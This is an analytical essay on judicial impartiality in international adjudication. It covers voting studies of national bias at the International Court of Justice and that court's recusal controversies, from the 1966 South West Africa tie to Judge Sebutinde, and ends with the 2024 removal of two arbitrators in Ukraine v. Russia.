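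One rough test of loyalty would be to check whether lawyers who sit repeatedly for different states vote for whichever state appointed them. Even if they do, each state might have chosen them for views they had already expressed on the question in that case. A losing opponent may care little whether the judge was loyal or sincerely agreed, since the vote was predictable either way. The difference matters for rules against bias, because a rule against accepting instructions or favours does not affect a judge who sincerely agrees with the appointing state.

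The working paper also looked for signs that party judges disguise their preference. An applicant must usually win every important question, such as jurisdiction and liability, while a respondent needs to win only one. Where the two roles were clear, judges from the respondent state supported it in 85 per cent of cases but on only 80 per cent of separate questions. Judges from the applicant state supported it in 77 per cent of cases and on 85 per cent of questions. Posner and de Figueiredo thought this was consistent with judges giving their own side the votes it needs and being more generous to the opponent elsewhere. The evidence is weak, because a judge who honestly accepts most of an applicant's arguments but finds one fatal flaw would produce a similar gap, and judges without ties showed a smaller gap of the same kind.

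Pressure from governments is another possible cause. An elected judge may want a second term or a government post afterwards, and the home state can help or obstruct both. Kirchmair repeats the story of an international judge whom the office of a large country's president called, told how to rule and threatened with blackmail. The judge refused. Votes alone cannot show how often such calls occur or succeed.

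The European Court of Human Rights makes a useful comparison because nobody chooses its national judges for a particular case. Each member state proposes three candidates, and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe elects one. That judge normally sits whenever an individual's complaint against the state goes to one of the larger panels. The individual has no equivalent judge to offset any bias in favour of the government.

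Erik Voeten (2008), in *The Impartiality of International Judges*, analysed dissents at the European Court of Human Rights and found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own governments. He found no systematic cultural or geopolitical bias. Judges from formerly socialist countries were more likely to find violations by their own governments, which suggests that their views on human rights mattered more than loyalty. An earlier comparison by Martin Kuijer, which Kirchmair cites, also found much weaker national bias at the European Court than at the International Court of Justice. The two courts hear very different disputes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of appointing a judge for one case. Rules can, however, address the career insecurity that Voeten linked to bias. European Court judges served renewable six-year terms when he wrote.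 Since 2010 they have served a single nine-year term, so they no longer depend on their governments for renomination.

### When the two votes cancel

A biased vote does not necessarily change a judgment. If fifteen judges with no tie to either state hear a case, eight votes decide it. If each state then adds a judge who always votes for it, there are seventeen judges and a majority is nine. Each state starts with one vote, so it still needs eight of the fifteen neutral judges.

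The same is true for any equal number of fixed votes. With *N* neutral judges and *k* fixed votes on each side, a majority is more than *N*/2 + *k* votes. Each side already has *k*, so it needs more than *N*/2 of the neutral judges. This also explains why the few exceptions among party judges have had little effect. In the cases Ma and Guo studied, these exceptions occurred only where the other judges agreed anyway.

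The calculation changes slightly if one of the fifteen elected judges is a national of a party. The opposing state adds a judge ad hoc, making a bench of sixteen with fourteen neutral judges. If those fourteen split seven to seven, the two fixed votes cancel and the full vote is tied at eight to eight. The President then has a casting vote and in effect votes twice, so it matters a great deal who holds the presidency.

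The President's casting vote broke a tie in two of the best-known cases in international law. In 1927 the Permanent Court split six to six over whether Turkey could prosecute an officer of a French steamer, the *Lotus*, after it collided with a Turkish vessel. The French and Turkish judges took opposite sides, and the President voted for Turkey. In 1966 the International Court split seven to seven over South Africa's rule in South West Africa, now Namibia. South Africa's judge ad hoc and the one chosen by Ethiopia and Liberia took opposite sides, and the President voted for South Africa. Many newly independent countries were so angry that they avoided the Court for years.

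Votes cast from national loyalty cancel out only if each side has the same number of them. In 1931 the Permanent Court advised, by eight votes to seven, that a planned customs union between Germany and Austria would breach Austria's international obligations. Suh notes that the French and Italian judges, whose governments opposed the union, voted with the majority, and the German judge with the minority. Without those three, the vote would have been six to six, and the President, Mineichiro Adatci, who had dissented, would have reversed the opinion with his casting vote. We cannot know whether the three judges voted from loyalty, or whether the other twelve would have voted the same way without them. But if the three votes were fixed by loyalty, opponents of the union needed only six of the other twelve judges, while supporters needed seven.

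The rule that treats states in the same interest as one party can still leave the bench uneven, because elected judges from a coalition's member states keep their seats. Chang points out that in Yugoslavia's cases against NATO members, five elected judges came from the defending states, while Yugoslavia could appoint only one judge.

In a tribunal of three where each side appoints one member, if both appointees always vote for the side that appointed them, their votes cancel and the presiding arbitrator decides alone. Any bias or mistake on the presiding arbitrator's part can then decide the case. A neutral majority of fifteen can still reach the right result when several of its members are mistaken.

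Counting votes in this way also leaves out persuasion. Judges talk before they vote, and a determined party judge may persuade colleagues. If both states have equally able judges, their influence may cancel out too, but the rules don't guarantee equal ability.

### Leanings among the other judges

The argument that the two party judges' votes cancel out assumes that the remaining judges are neutral. If many of those judges lean politically towards one side, adding a judge for each party does not correct the imbalance.

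A mild preference that many judges share can distort results more than one completely loyal judge. If fifteen judges vote independently and each is equally likely to vote for either state, each state wins half the time. If a shared outlook makes each judge 60 per cent likely to vote for one state, that state wins about 79 per cent of its cases. At 70 per cent it wins about 95 per cent. Adding two opposing judges ad hoc leaves these figures unchanged, because each side still needs eight of the fifteen. A single loyal judge without a counterpart could change the result only if the other fifteen had split eight to seven against that judge's side, which happens about one time in five when the fifteen are neutral.

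It is harder to tell whether the Court has such preferences, and studies have reached different conclusions. Posner and de Figueiredo tested whether judges favour states that resemble their own. For wealth, they took the gap in income per person between the judge's state and the respondent and subtracted the gap between the judge's state and the applicant, so a positive number means the judge's state is closer in wealth to the applicant. They did the same with democracy scores. In the published article, they reported strong evidence that judges favour states of similar wealth, weaker evidence for similar political systems, still weaker evidence for similar cultures, and little or no evidence for regional and military alliances.

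Kirchmair objected that democracies may win more often before democratic judges because authoritarian states break international law more often. That would explain why authoritarian states lose, but not why judges from democracies and judges from dictatorships vote differently in the same case. A more serious weakness is that, in the working paper, Posner and de Figueiredo had the income figures they needed for only about half of the votes.

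Ma and Guo found no effect of wealth in their later sample, and the effect of democracy disappeared once they accounted for the judges' ties to the parties. They found a possible effect of language. Judges without ties supported respondents that shared their state's majority language in 11 of 14 votes, but supported such applicants in only 7 of 16. Eighteen cases are probably too few to show that the wealth effect has gone or that a language effect exists.

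Chang asked instead whether judges from similar countries vote with each other. Since many judges never sat together, he measured how often the judges from each country agreed with those from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. He defined the distance between two countries as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their rates. Before 1967, for example, Indian judges agreed with French judges in 33 per cent of votes, while Pakistani judges did so in 78 per cent. This difference accounts for most of the distance between India and Pakistan. Chang found that judges from states with regional or military ties voted more alike, contrary to earlier studies. This does not quite contradict Posner and de Figueiredo, because judges can agree with one another without favouring a party from their own bloc.

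Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, compared judges' voting with that of their own governments. From the Court's divided votes up to January 2023, he estimated an "ideal point" for each judge, a position on a scale that places judges who often vote together close to one another. He compared these with similar estimates for states, which earlier researchers had derived from votes in the UN General Assembly. Both judges and states divided mainly between pro-Western and anti-Western positions. The further apart two states were in the Assembly, the more likely their judges were to disagree, and judges from more pro-Western states were less likely to support anti-Western positions in court. Judges can vote this way without instructions, because legal training and a career in government service could give judges and diplomats from the same country a similar outlook.

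In a 2016 case with such a division, the President's casting vote decided the result. The Marshall Islands had sued Britain for failing to negotiate nuclear disarmament, and the Court dismissed the case because it found that the two states had no legal dispute. The President, Ronny Abraham of France, broke an eight-to-eight tie. The British judge and the Marshall Islands' judge ad hoc were on opposite sides, so the other fourteen judges had also split evenly. Six of the eight judges who voted to dismiss came from states with nuclear weapons, as Kirchmair points out, and none of the other eight did. The six may have been sincere in their view of what counts as a legal dispute, but the Marshall Islands' right to choose a judge did not protect it from a view they shared.

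Most cases divide the Court less sharply. Chang examined 346 claims in contentious cases, leaving out the votes of party judges, and found that the remaining judges were unanimous or had a single dissenter in 62 per cent of them. Dyevre's estimates use only divided votes, so they describe how the judges split when they disagree, but not how often they disagree.

In August 2004, a working paper by Posner and de Figueiredo included a tentative forecast of Yugoslavia's case against France over the NATO bombing. Their model, which relied mainly on the characteristics of the judges' states and the parties, produced an eight to eight tie that the Court's Chinese President would break in favour of France. France won that December, but by a unanimous vote on jurisdiction.

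## Recusal at the International Court of Justice

A government that can predict how a judge will vote has a reason to want that judge off the case. A party at the International Court of Justice can object to a judge, but the other judges decide, and according to Just Security's *From Bench to Ballot*, they have never upheld such an objection. Judges leave cases fairly often, but at least formally, they withdraw.

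### What the Statute provides

Article 17 bars judges from any case in which they have "previously taken part", whether as agent (a state's official representative before the Court), counsel or advocate for a party, as a member of another court or a commission of enquiry, or "in any other capacity". The Court has read the last phrase narrowly, despite its broad wording. The Court also settles any doubt about whether the bar applies.

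Article 24 is broader. A judge who thinks they should not take part in a case "for some special reason" must tell the President, who can also raise such a reason with the judge. If the two disagree, the Court decides. A standard commentary quoted by Just Security takes "special" to mean particular to the case rather than exceptionally serious, so a family tie or a newspaper remark could count.

Under Article 18, a judge can be dismissed from the Court altogether only if the other members unanimously agree that the judge "has ceased to fulfill the required conditions". On a full Court, fourteen judges would have to agree, so any one of them could prevent a dismissal.

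These articles don't give a state the right to have a challenge heard in public. Under the Court's rules, a party may write to the President in confidence about facts that might disqualify a judge, and the Court can then rule by order. Much depends on the President, who also guides the private deliberations and has the casting vote, as EJIL: Talk!'s *First Among Equals* (2026) explains. If the judges vote on a challenge, they are ruling on a colleague they may sit with for years. Because the letters are confidential and the Court often publishes no reasons, outsiders may not know whether anyone objected or why a judge is absent from a case.

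### Reasons given and withheld

Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka did not sit in Nauru's case against Australia over phosphate mining. He had chaired a commission of inquiry whose report might be relevant, according to the explanation that Just Security quotes. Readers can check this reason against Article 17, which mentions commissions of enquiry, and see that he was right to withdraw. In 1954 the French judge Jules Basdevant withdrew under Article 24 from an advisory case about the awards of a tribunal whose president was his daughter, Suzanne Bastid. His reason is just as easy to assess, and it gives later judges some idea of what might count as a "special reason".

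The Romanian judge Bogdan Aurescu took no part in the order of 5 December 2025 that admitted Russia's counter-claims against Ukraine, and the Court did not explain his absence. Ori Pomson, a reader of Miłosz Gapsa's post on EJIL: Talk!, assumed that Aurescu had withdrawn under Article 17 because he had been Romania's agent when it intervened at an earlier stage of the same case. Gapsa thought that Aurescu's political activity as Romania's foreign minister had probably played a part too.

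The two explanations imply different rules. If Pomson is right, Aurescu's withdrawal was a routine use of Article 17. If Gapsa is right, a judge should withdraw because of views expressed in political office, which the Court has refused to require whenever a party has asked. The question is likely to return soon. According to *‘Troubling résumés’* (Eichner, 2026), François Alabrune, a French diplomat who joins the Court in February 2027, represented France in the same case. If the Court had explained Aurescu's withdrawal, even in one sentence, Ukraine and Russia would have known what to expect. Judges sometimes withdraw for private reasons, such as illness, but the Court could at least name the article that applies.

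### Zafrulla Khan and the tied vote of 1966

The most consequential withdrawal in the Court's history, and one of the worst explained, helped produce the tie of July 1966 over South West Africa, which the President's casting vote resolved in South Africa's favour. The Court had held in 1962, by eight votes to seven, that it could hear the case, but in 1966 it found that the claimants, Ethiopia and Liberia, had no legal right or interest in the matter. *The World Court*, a newspaper analysis from the same week, pointed out that six of the seven judges who rejected the claims had been in the minority in 1962.

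Three members of the Court did not vote. According to an introductory note to the judgment of the International Court of Justice (1966), one had fallen ill, one had joined the Court during the proceedings, and Sir Muhammad Zafrulla Khan of Pakistan had "disqualified himself". Khan's vote would have broken the tie. Nobody can be sure how he would have voted, but he had voted with the majority in two earlier opinions on the United Nations' supervision of the territory, and Ethiopia and Liberia had at one point chosen him as their judge ad hoc.

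It is doubtful that Zafrulla Khan really disqualified himself. Kattan (2014), in *Decolonizing the International Court of Justice*, drew on archives in four countries and an unpublished manuscript by Sir Percy Spender, the Australian President of the Court, and concluded that Zafrulla Khan "was forced to recuse himself". Spender had told him that there was a special reason why he should not sit. In Spender's account, Zafrulla Khan then came to a meeting of the judges, gave his side, answered questions and left so that the others could talk. But Zafrulla Khan recalled making only a brief statement before he withdrew. He had not wanted to be there for the discussion, because he did not know what the special reason was.

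There was a reasonable argument for excluding Zafrulla Khan. Ethiopia and Liberia had named him as their judge ad hoc in this case before replacing him in May 1962 with the chief justice of Nigeria. If he had then sat as an elected judge, the bench would have included two people the applicants had chosen for the case at some point. The Court could have published that reason, and many people would have accepted it. Instead, Spender handled the matter in private. He was badly placed to do so because he had been in the minority in 1962, and Zafrulla Khan's departure left an even number of judges, with Spender holding the casting vote. This doesn't prove that Spender acted in bad faith.

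No party is known to have requested the private pressure that kept Zafrulla Khan off the case. Kattan found no South African objection to him in the published correspondence or the archives, and South Africa had supported his candidacy for the Court in 1954 and 1963. South Africa did formally object to another judge in the same case, Luis Padilla Nervo of Mexico, because of his work as a diplomat at the United Nations. The Court rejected that objection in March 1965, and Padilla Nervo went on to vote against South Africa.

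### South Africa's three objections in 1971

When the Security Council asked the Court about Namibia, South Africa objected to three judges: Padilla Nervo, Platon Morozov of the Soviet Union, and Zafrulla Khan, who had become President of the Court. All three had represented their governments in UN bodies that dealt with the territory.

On 26 January 1971 the Court issued three short orders announcing the results without giving reasons. It unanimously rejected the objection to Padilla Nervo, but rejected the objection to Morozov by only ten votes to four. The Morozov order does not name the four, but it lists Zafrulla Khan and Padilla Nervo among the fourteen judges who took part. Two judges whom South Africa wanted removed therefore helped decide whether a third should stay, although the objections to all three rested on similar grounds. This is an odd way to judge impartiality, but their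 votes could not have changed the result, since without them the objection would still have failed by at least eight votes to four.

The International Court of Justice gave its reasons in June, in *Legal consequences for States of the continued presence of South Africa* (1971). It held that a judge's earlier work as a government's representative at the United Nations did not count as taking part in the case. For Padilla Nervo, it relied on its 1965 decision.

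Morozov's case was harder because he had helped draft a 1968 Security Council resolution on the trial of thirty-seven South West Africans in Pretoria. The resolution's preamble took into account the General Assembly's decision to end South Africa's mandate, and the Court now had to consider the effects of that decision. South Africa's written statement had not mentioned Morozov's part in the drafting, but the Court considered it anyway. It noted, correctly, that judges had sat before in cases about texts they had helped write. A drafter may understand a text better than anyone, but someone who has publicly relied on a decision may find it awkward to conclude later that the decision was invalid.

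Just Security recounts that Morozov later read a newspaper during the oral argument and ignored one of the parties. Zafrulla Khan presided over the Court when it gave its opinion, which went against South Africa.

### Israel's objection to Judge Elaraby

In December 2003 the UN General Assembly asked the Court for an opinion on the legal consequences of the wall Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory. Israel wrote to the Court twice about Nabil Elaraby, the Egyptian judge, the second time in confidence. He had twice been chief legal adviser to Egypt's foreign ministry between 1976 and 1987, had advised the Egyptian delegation at the Camp David talks in 1978, and had later represented Egypt in the General Assembly special session that made the request. He had also given an interview to an Egyptian newspaper in August 2001, two months before his election to the Court.

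In *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall* (2004), the International Court of Justice rejected the objection to Elaraby's participation by thirteen votes to one. Elaraby did not vote. The majority reasoned that he had acted as a diplomat, mostly many years before the question of the wall arose, that he had left the special session before it took up the wall, and that in the interview he had "expressed no opinion on the question put in the present case". It therefore concluded that he had not taken part in the case in any capacity.

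The dissenter was Thomas Buergenthal, an American and a survivor of Auschwitz. Buergenthal (2004), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Buergenthal*, agreed with the majority about Elaraby's diplomatic career, because a diplomat states his government's views, not necessarily his own. He treated the interview differently because Elaraby was by then speaking only for himself. In it, Elaraby said that the occupation was against international law, accused Israel of "attempts to confuse the issues", and said that Israel could negotiate over security but not over whether to leave.

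Buergenthal conceded that none of this concerned the wall itself. But to assess the wall, the Court also had to assess the arguments about the surrounding conflict, and Elaraby had publicly cast doubt on the credibility of one side's arguments. Buergenthal thought this created an appearance of bias, and that any court must act on such an appearance whether or not its statute says so. He added that he did not doubt the integrity of Elaraby, whom he called a good friend.

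The majority asked whether Elaraby had taken part in this case, which is the test in Article 17, while Buergenthal asked how Elaraby's words would look to others, which is closer to the "justifiable doubts" test that arbitrators face. The majority's answer under Article 17 is hard to fault. But although the majority mentioned Article 24 at the start of the order, it never considered in its reasoning whether the interview was a "special reason" under that article. This omission is the weakest part of the decision, because Article 24 exists for problems that fall outside Article 17.

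Rosalyn Higgins and Pieter Kooijmans, two of the thirteen judges who voted to let Elaraby sit, had been stricter with themselves in an earlier case, over Yugoslavia's attempt to reopen a judgment in its dispute with Bosnia. Both withdrew from that case because of positions they had already expressed on related matters, according to *From One ICJ to Another* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), by the legal scholar Juliette McIntyre. Carl-August Fleischhauer did the same. Their earlier positions may have been closer to the issues in that case than Elaraby's interview was to the issues in the wall case. It is also easier for judges to withdraw from a case than to remove a colleague from one.

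### Nawaf Salam

The objections to Elaraby and to the three judges in 1971 concerned what they had done before joining the Court, but Nawaf Salam's political life continued after he became a judge in February 2018. He had previously been Lebanon's ambassador to the United Nations, where he spoke up for Palestinian rights. From 2019 to 2022 his name came up in every major round of consultations on a new Lebanese prime minister, and Just Security reports that each time he received the second-highest number of endorsements. He never declared himself a candidate, but he reportedly welcomed the nominations, and in 2021 he published a book of essays on Lebanon's political future.

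In February 2024 Salam became President of the Court, a few days after its first order in South Africa's genocide case against Israel. He resigned on 14 January 2025 to become prime minister-designate, and publicly called Israel an "enemy" the same day.

A Just Security article argues that Salam may have broken Article 16, which forbids judges to "exercise any political or administrative function", and should probably have withdrawn from cases about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict under Article 24. The Article 16 argument is weak because, as the piece acknowledges, a person whom members of parliament put forward for an office does not yet exercise its functions. The case for withdrawal seems stronger, because a judge who may soon need the votes of Lebanese politicians has something to lose by ruling for Israel, even if he never thinks about it. In 2024, supporters of Hezbollah accused Salam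 of siding with Israel after one of the Court's orders. His record as an ambassador would not have disqualified him under the 1971 and 2004 decisions.

Salam was a politician forming a government when he called Israel an enemy, and Lebanon and Israel have formally been at war since 1948. The remark is a reason to wonder about his earlier state of mind, but it is weak evidence of how he read the Genocide Convention.

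Israel never formally challenged Salam, so the Court had nothing to rule on. Just Security suggests that Israel may have expected to lose, or that a gap in the rules may explain its silence. A party is supposed to send its objection to the President in confidence, but the rules do not make clear what it should do when the objection is to the President. Just Security proposed a procedure for such cases, along with guidance on political activity and wider scrutiny of what judges do outside the Court. Another judge, Awn Al-Khasawneh, had left the Court in 2011 to become prime minister of Jordan, but unlike Salam he had not spent years as a possible candidate.

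### Julia Sebutinde

Julia Sebutinde of Uganda, the Court's Vice-President, had been the only judge to oppose every measure in the first order on Gaza, in January 2024. Reuters' *Uganda says judge’s dissent from World Court ruling on Israel* reported that Uganda's government said at the time that her position was "her own individual and independent opinion". That July she dissented from the advisory opinion that Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory was unlawful. Dissents are not evidence of bias, and McIntyre notes that they can show independence.

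The controversy concerns a talk she gave at Watoto Church in Kampala on 10 August 2025. Three days later the Ugandan newspaper *Daily Monitor* reported that she had said "the Lord is counting on me to stand on the side of Israel". It also quoted her as saying that the whole world had been against Israel, "including my country", and that events in the Middle East were signs of the End Times.

The International Commission of Jurists (2025), a non-governmental organization of judges and lawyers, wrote to the Court's President, Yuji Iwasawa, on 22 August. It asked him to investigate the remarks, to remove Sebutinde from South Africa's case immediately, during the investigation, and to take remedial action if the remarks proved accurate. MPAC, a Nigerian advocacy group, also petitioned the Court to remove her.

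Nobody disputes the date and place of the talk, but the wording comes from press reports. The Commission called the remarks "apparently made" and made its conclusions conditional on the quotations being accurate. Sebutinde does not seem to have publicly confirmed or disputed them.

If the quotations are accurate, Sebutinde's remarks are worse than anything Elaraby said. He was a private citizen talking about a conflict, while she was a sitting judge who gave a non-legal reason for supporting a party to a pending case. McIntyre reads her words as an announcement of how she will vote. But she was describing how people had treated her after a vote she had already cast, and may have meant that her faith gave her the courage to stand alone. Even so, a South African lawyer who heard her would have good reason to doubt that further argument could change her mind.

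Article 17 probably does not apply, since Sebutinde has taken part in the case only as a judge. That leaves Article 24, under which either she or the President would have to act first. The lawyers who commented in Middle East Eye's *After recent comments, should Julia Sebutinde still serve on Israel cases* mostly thought her remarks damaging, but they disagreed about what should be done. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, wanted her to withdraw if her beliefs prevented her from assessing Israel's conduct objectively. Michael Becker, who used to work at the Court, called the remarks "deeply inappropriate" but thought the Court might do best to do nothing, because a ruling against her could invite bad-faith accusations against other judges. He knew of no judge who had withdrawn under pressure from a President or a party, but Kattan's account of Zafrulla Khan describes such a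 case.

McIntyre thought that Sebutinde should step aside, but she also criticized the Commission's letter for requesting both an investigation and the result that the investigation was supposed to determine. She argued that such a letter from a well-known body of jurists might make the Court appear to give in to outside pressure. Her point is fair about the request for immediate removal but less persuasive against the request to investigate, since the Court's own procedure is confidential and outsiders have no other way to raise the matter.

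As of December 2026, the Court does not appear to have published any decision about the remarks, though the President or a party may have taken confidential steps. EJIL: Talk! reported in November that Sebutinde's ordinary three-year term as Vice-President ends in February 2027 and that she will remain a judge. The case will last well beyond that. In May 2026 the Court gave South Africa until November 2027 to file its next pleading and Israel until May 2029 to answer it, according to SAnews' *Presidency notes latest ICJ order in South Africa’s genocide case against Israel* (2026).

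### How high the threshold should be

The best argument for a high threshold is that nearly everyone qualified to be a judge of the Court has represented or advised a government, whether as an ambassador, a government lawyer or a professor. In November 2026 states elected five judges, and Eichner reports that three of them had worked for states in proceedings about Israel. Mahmoud Hmoud had worked for Jordan, Dapo Akande for Japan and Phoebe Okowa for Namibia. Hmoud had also accused Israel of war crimes at the Security Council in October 2023, as Jordan's ambassador. The Yeshiva World's *STACKED BENCH* reported a complaint by Danny Danon, Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, that the choice of such judges "casts a heavy shadow" over the Court's ability to judge Israel without bias. If such work were enough to disqualify a judge, Israel could remove three of the fifteen judges from its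 cases, and a state with more opponents could remove more.

The Court also has no substitute judges, so when an elected judge withdraws from a case, the seat usually stays empty, whereas an arbitral tribunal normally replaces a member who leaves. Each successful objection therefore changes the balance of votes, and a full bench of fifteen that loses one judge can tie. The 1966 vote shows how much that can matter. A state that expected a close result would have a strong reason to search the judges' past speeches for grounds to object.

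Sir Christopher Greenwood, a former judge of the Court, relied on the Elaraby decision in a 2024 arbitration between Ukraine and Russia. *Dissenting Opinion of Sir Christopher Greenwood* stresses that thirteen judges rejected Israel's challenge even though the interview concerned the background to the question before them. The vote was thirteen to one, but all thirteen were ruling on a colleague, and most of them could expect objections to their own pasts if the threshold for recusal were lowered.

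Few judges come to the Court without a past, but some of what they have said could still be grounds for recusal. Buergenthal's distinction between official and personal statements would have protected most former diplomats, including Hmoud for his speech at the Security Council, and still excluded Elaraby. The distinction is imperfect because governments tend to appoint ambassadors who believe in their policies, so a diplomat's private opinion may be the same as the official one. But it would leave the Court with enough judges, and a state could not use it to remove everyone who had once worked for a government.

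The Court has never upheld an objection to a judge, but this is weaker evidence against it than it seems. Judges with an obvious conflict, such as Weeramantry, tend to withdraw before anyone asks, so the objections that reach a vote are the doubtful ones. This does not explain why the Court so rarely gives reasons. If it had explained its refusal to remove Sebutinde, South Africa would have been no worse off, and both states would have learned what a judge may say about a pending case.

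The Court has found it easier to make general rules than to rule on individual judges. It has banned its members from sitting as arbitrators in commercial and investment disputes and limited their work in arbitrations between states, as Just Security notes. Such rules apply to everyone from a fixed date, so no judge has to vote against a colleague. The Court could make similar rules on political candidacies and public remarks about pending cases, but its published guidance on outside activities does not mention political involvement.

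## Ukraine v. Russia: arbitrators removed for a vote in a learned society

No state has persuaded the International Court of Justice to remove a judge, but when states go to arbitration instead, challenges sometimes succeed. On 6 March 2024 a tribunal in a case between Ukraine and Russia upheld challenges to two of its five members, including its president, because they had voted for a public statement condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The tribunal took its test from an earlier case in which the challenge had failed.

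### The Chagos challenge

In that earlier case, Mauritius had sued Britain over a marine reserve around the Chagos Archipelago, Indian Ocean islands that both countries claimed. Britain appointed Sir Christopher Greenwood to the tribunal, and in 2011 Mauritius challenged him because of his work for the British government. The other arbitrators, including Rüdiger Wolfrum and James Kateka, dismissed the challenge.

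Mauritius's challenge probably failed in large part because of the rules the tribunal applied. Mauritius had brought the case under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which does not explain when a party can have an arbitrator removed, so it relied on texts from other kinds of arbitration, particularly the International Bar Association's guidelines on conflicts of interest. The tribunal considered these texts irrelevant. It judged arbitrators in a case between states only by the convention and the practice of courts and tribunals that hear such cases. That practice is lenient about work for governments, as the International Court's decisions on former diplomats show, so Mauritius had a much weaker argument without the guidelines.

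*Decision on Challenges* (2024), the ruling in the Ukrainian case, keeps the Chagos tribunal's test. The Permanent Court of Arbitration published the ruling as the tribunal's registry. A challenger must prove that, by the standards of cases between states, there are "justifiable grounds for doubting the independence and impartiality of that arbitrator" in the particular case. According to Ukraine's lawyers, the Chagos tribunal also expressly rejected the "appearance of bias" test that Judge Buergenthal had wanted the International Court to apply to Judge Elaraby. The two tests are hard to tell apart, since both depend on what a reasonable outsider would think. The Chagos test differs mainly in putting the burden of proof on the challenger and limiting which precedents count.

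### Three ships and five arbitrators

On 24 and 25 November 2018 Russian forces stopped three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, which joins the Black Sea to the Sea of Azov, and detained the 24 people on board. Ukraine began arbitration on 1 April 2019 under Annex VII of the law of the sea convention.

Annex VII provides for five arbitrators. Each side appoints one, who may be its own national. The two sides are supposed to agree on the other three, who normally come from other countries, and to choose the tribunal's president from among them. If they cannot agree within 60 days, either side has two weeks to ask the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a court in Hamburg, to make the remaining appointments. That court's president has 30 days to choose from a list of government nominees, "in consultation with the parties". The tribunal that decided the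 *Alabama* claims also had one arbitrator appointed by each side and three from other countries.

Ukraine appointed Greenwood. Russia appointed Vladimir Golitsyn and, after his death in March 2023, the Russian law professor Alexander Vylegzhanin. The two states could not agree on the other three arbitrators, so the Hamburg court's president, Jin-Hyun Paik, appointed Donald McRae as president of the tribunal and Wolfrum and Gudmundur Eiriksson as members.

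In June 2022 the tribunal narrowed the case. The convention allows states to keep disputes about military activities out of arbitration, so the tribunal held that it could not rule on the first confrontation between the two navies but could rule on the later detention of the ships and crews. It put off deciding when the military activities had ended during the pursuit and arrest.

### The declaration of 1 March 2022

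McRae and Wolfrum both belonged to the Institute of International Law, a learned society. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, the Institute's officers sent members a draft declaration. To save time, they allowed no formal amendments, and online voting closed on 1 March. The text denounced "the aggression for which the Russian Federation is responsible", rejected any legal justification for it, and held Russia responsible for a serious breach of basic rules of international law. Members adopted it by 110 votes to none, with 5 abstentions.

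McRae and Wolfrum voted for it and did not tell the parties, though both had disclosed much smaller things when they joined the tribunal in 2019. McRae had mentioned that he sometimes met three of the lawyers in the case at the Institute's meetings, and Wolfrum that he had agreed to teach a course at the Russian Academy of Sciences.

Some other members told the Institute that they were abstaining or not voting because of a duty of discretion. Russia pointed out that Paik and Vaughan Lowe, who were arbitrators in another case between the two countries, had not supported the declaration, and neither had one of Ukraine's own lawyers. Ukraine replied that Bing Bing Jia, whom Russia had hired as counsel in November 2022, had voted in favour.

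The Institute published the declaration at once, but named those who voted for it only in its yearbook, which came out in print in June 2023. On 9 October 2023, the tribunal put off a Russian request to suspend the case over Ukraine's unpaid share of the costs, and began planning a hearing. Russia raised the matter of the vote in a letter to the tribunal eight days later, and made a formal challenge on 24 November. Ukraine called the challenge another attempt at delay. It may have been, but an objection made for tactical reasons can still be sound.

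Both arbitrators defended themselves in writing. McRae said he had thought about the vote at length and concluded that the Institute ought to take a position, but that the declaration was the Institute's and concerned later, unrelated events. Wolfrum described the arbitration as a technical case about the movements of two groups of ships, not about the general relationship between Russia and Ukraine.

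### The decision of 6 March 2024

The tribunal's rules did not provide for challenges, so the three remaining members decided this one by majority vote. They were Eiriksson, who presided, and one arbitrator appointed by each side.

Both states accepted the Chagos test, which the three arbitrators read as the usual justifiable doubts test. A reasonable outsider, not just the challenger, must think it likely that something other than the merits of the case might influence the arbitrator. This test is easier to meet than the ICSID Convention's test for investment arbitration, which requires a challenger to show a "manifest lack" of impartiality.

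Ukraine wanted the tribunal to follow Chagos strictly and ignore commercial and investment cases. The arbitrators decided instead to rely mainly on practice between states but to consider other decisions where these helped, because investment tribunals had dealt with many situations that had not yet arisen between states. They added that a relationship with a state will often be acceptable even if a similar one with a company would not be. They also suggested that investment and commercial tribunals might be more forgiving of an arbitrator's remarks on matters outside the dispute, while in a case between states the wider relations between the two could matter. An arbitrator in a case between states may therefore be freer than others to work for governments but less free to criticize them.

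The three members next considered disclosure. Arbitrators had to report anything "likely to give rise to justifiable doubts", a broader category than facts that justify removal, so an arbitrator who discloses something is not admitting that they should be removed. McRae and Wolfrum should have disclosed their votes, but the three members did not treat the omission as a sign of bias. They accepted that it was "an aberration on the part of two conscientious arbitrators" rather than an attempt to hide something.

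Ukraine also argued that Russia had waited too long. It relied on a 30-day limit in the Permanent Court's optional rules for disputes between states, and on a press report that Russia had known about the votes by 1 September 2023. Russia refused to say when it had found out, citing the confidentiality of other proceedings. The arbitrators called the matter "murky" but did not need to resolve it. They treated the 30-day limit as a guide and thought a delay of about six weeks, from 1 September to 17 October, reasonable.

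Eiriksson and Vylegzhanin applied the test in two paragraphs. In the first, they simply concluded that the votes raised justifiable doubts about the two arbitrators' impartiality. In the second, they acknowledged that the answer depended on how a reasonable observer would relate the declaration to the case. They could not separate the declaration from the case as narrowly as Greenwood did, because Russia had used its armed and police forces against another state's military vessels and allegedly violated the crews' rights. They upheld the challenges by two votes to one, and McRae and Wolfrum resigned the same day.

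Russia's appointee voted for Russia's challenge and Ukraine's appointee voted against it, so Eiriksson in effect decided alone. The challenge had removed two of the three outside members from the tribunal before it decided whether they should return, leaving one neutral vote where there had been a neutral majority.

### Greenwood's dissent and issue conflict

Greenwood agreed with the majority about the test but stressed its last part, which requires doubts about an arbitrator in a particular case. The declaration concerned military operations that began in February 2022, more than three years after the incident, and could not affect whether Russia's conduct in 2018 was lawful. It also applied different rules, on the use of force, self-determination and non-intervention, none of which the tribunal still had to consider. The tribunal had already held that it could not rule on military activities,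 which were the declaration's only subject.

Lawyers use "issue conflict" to mean a possible bias that comes from views an arbitrator has already expressed on a question, rather than from a tie to a party. Mauritius had complained about Greenwood's ties to Britain, whereas Russia complained only about what McRae and Wolfrum had endorsed. An arbitrator who has expressed an opinion may have prejudged the legal or factual question or become hostile to one of the parties, and Greenwood considered both possibilities. He thought there was plainly no prejudgment, since McRae and Wolfrum had taken no position on when military activities ended or whether the detention was lawful.

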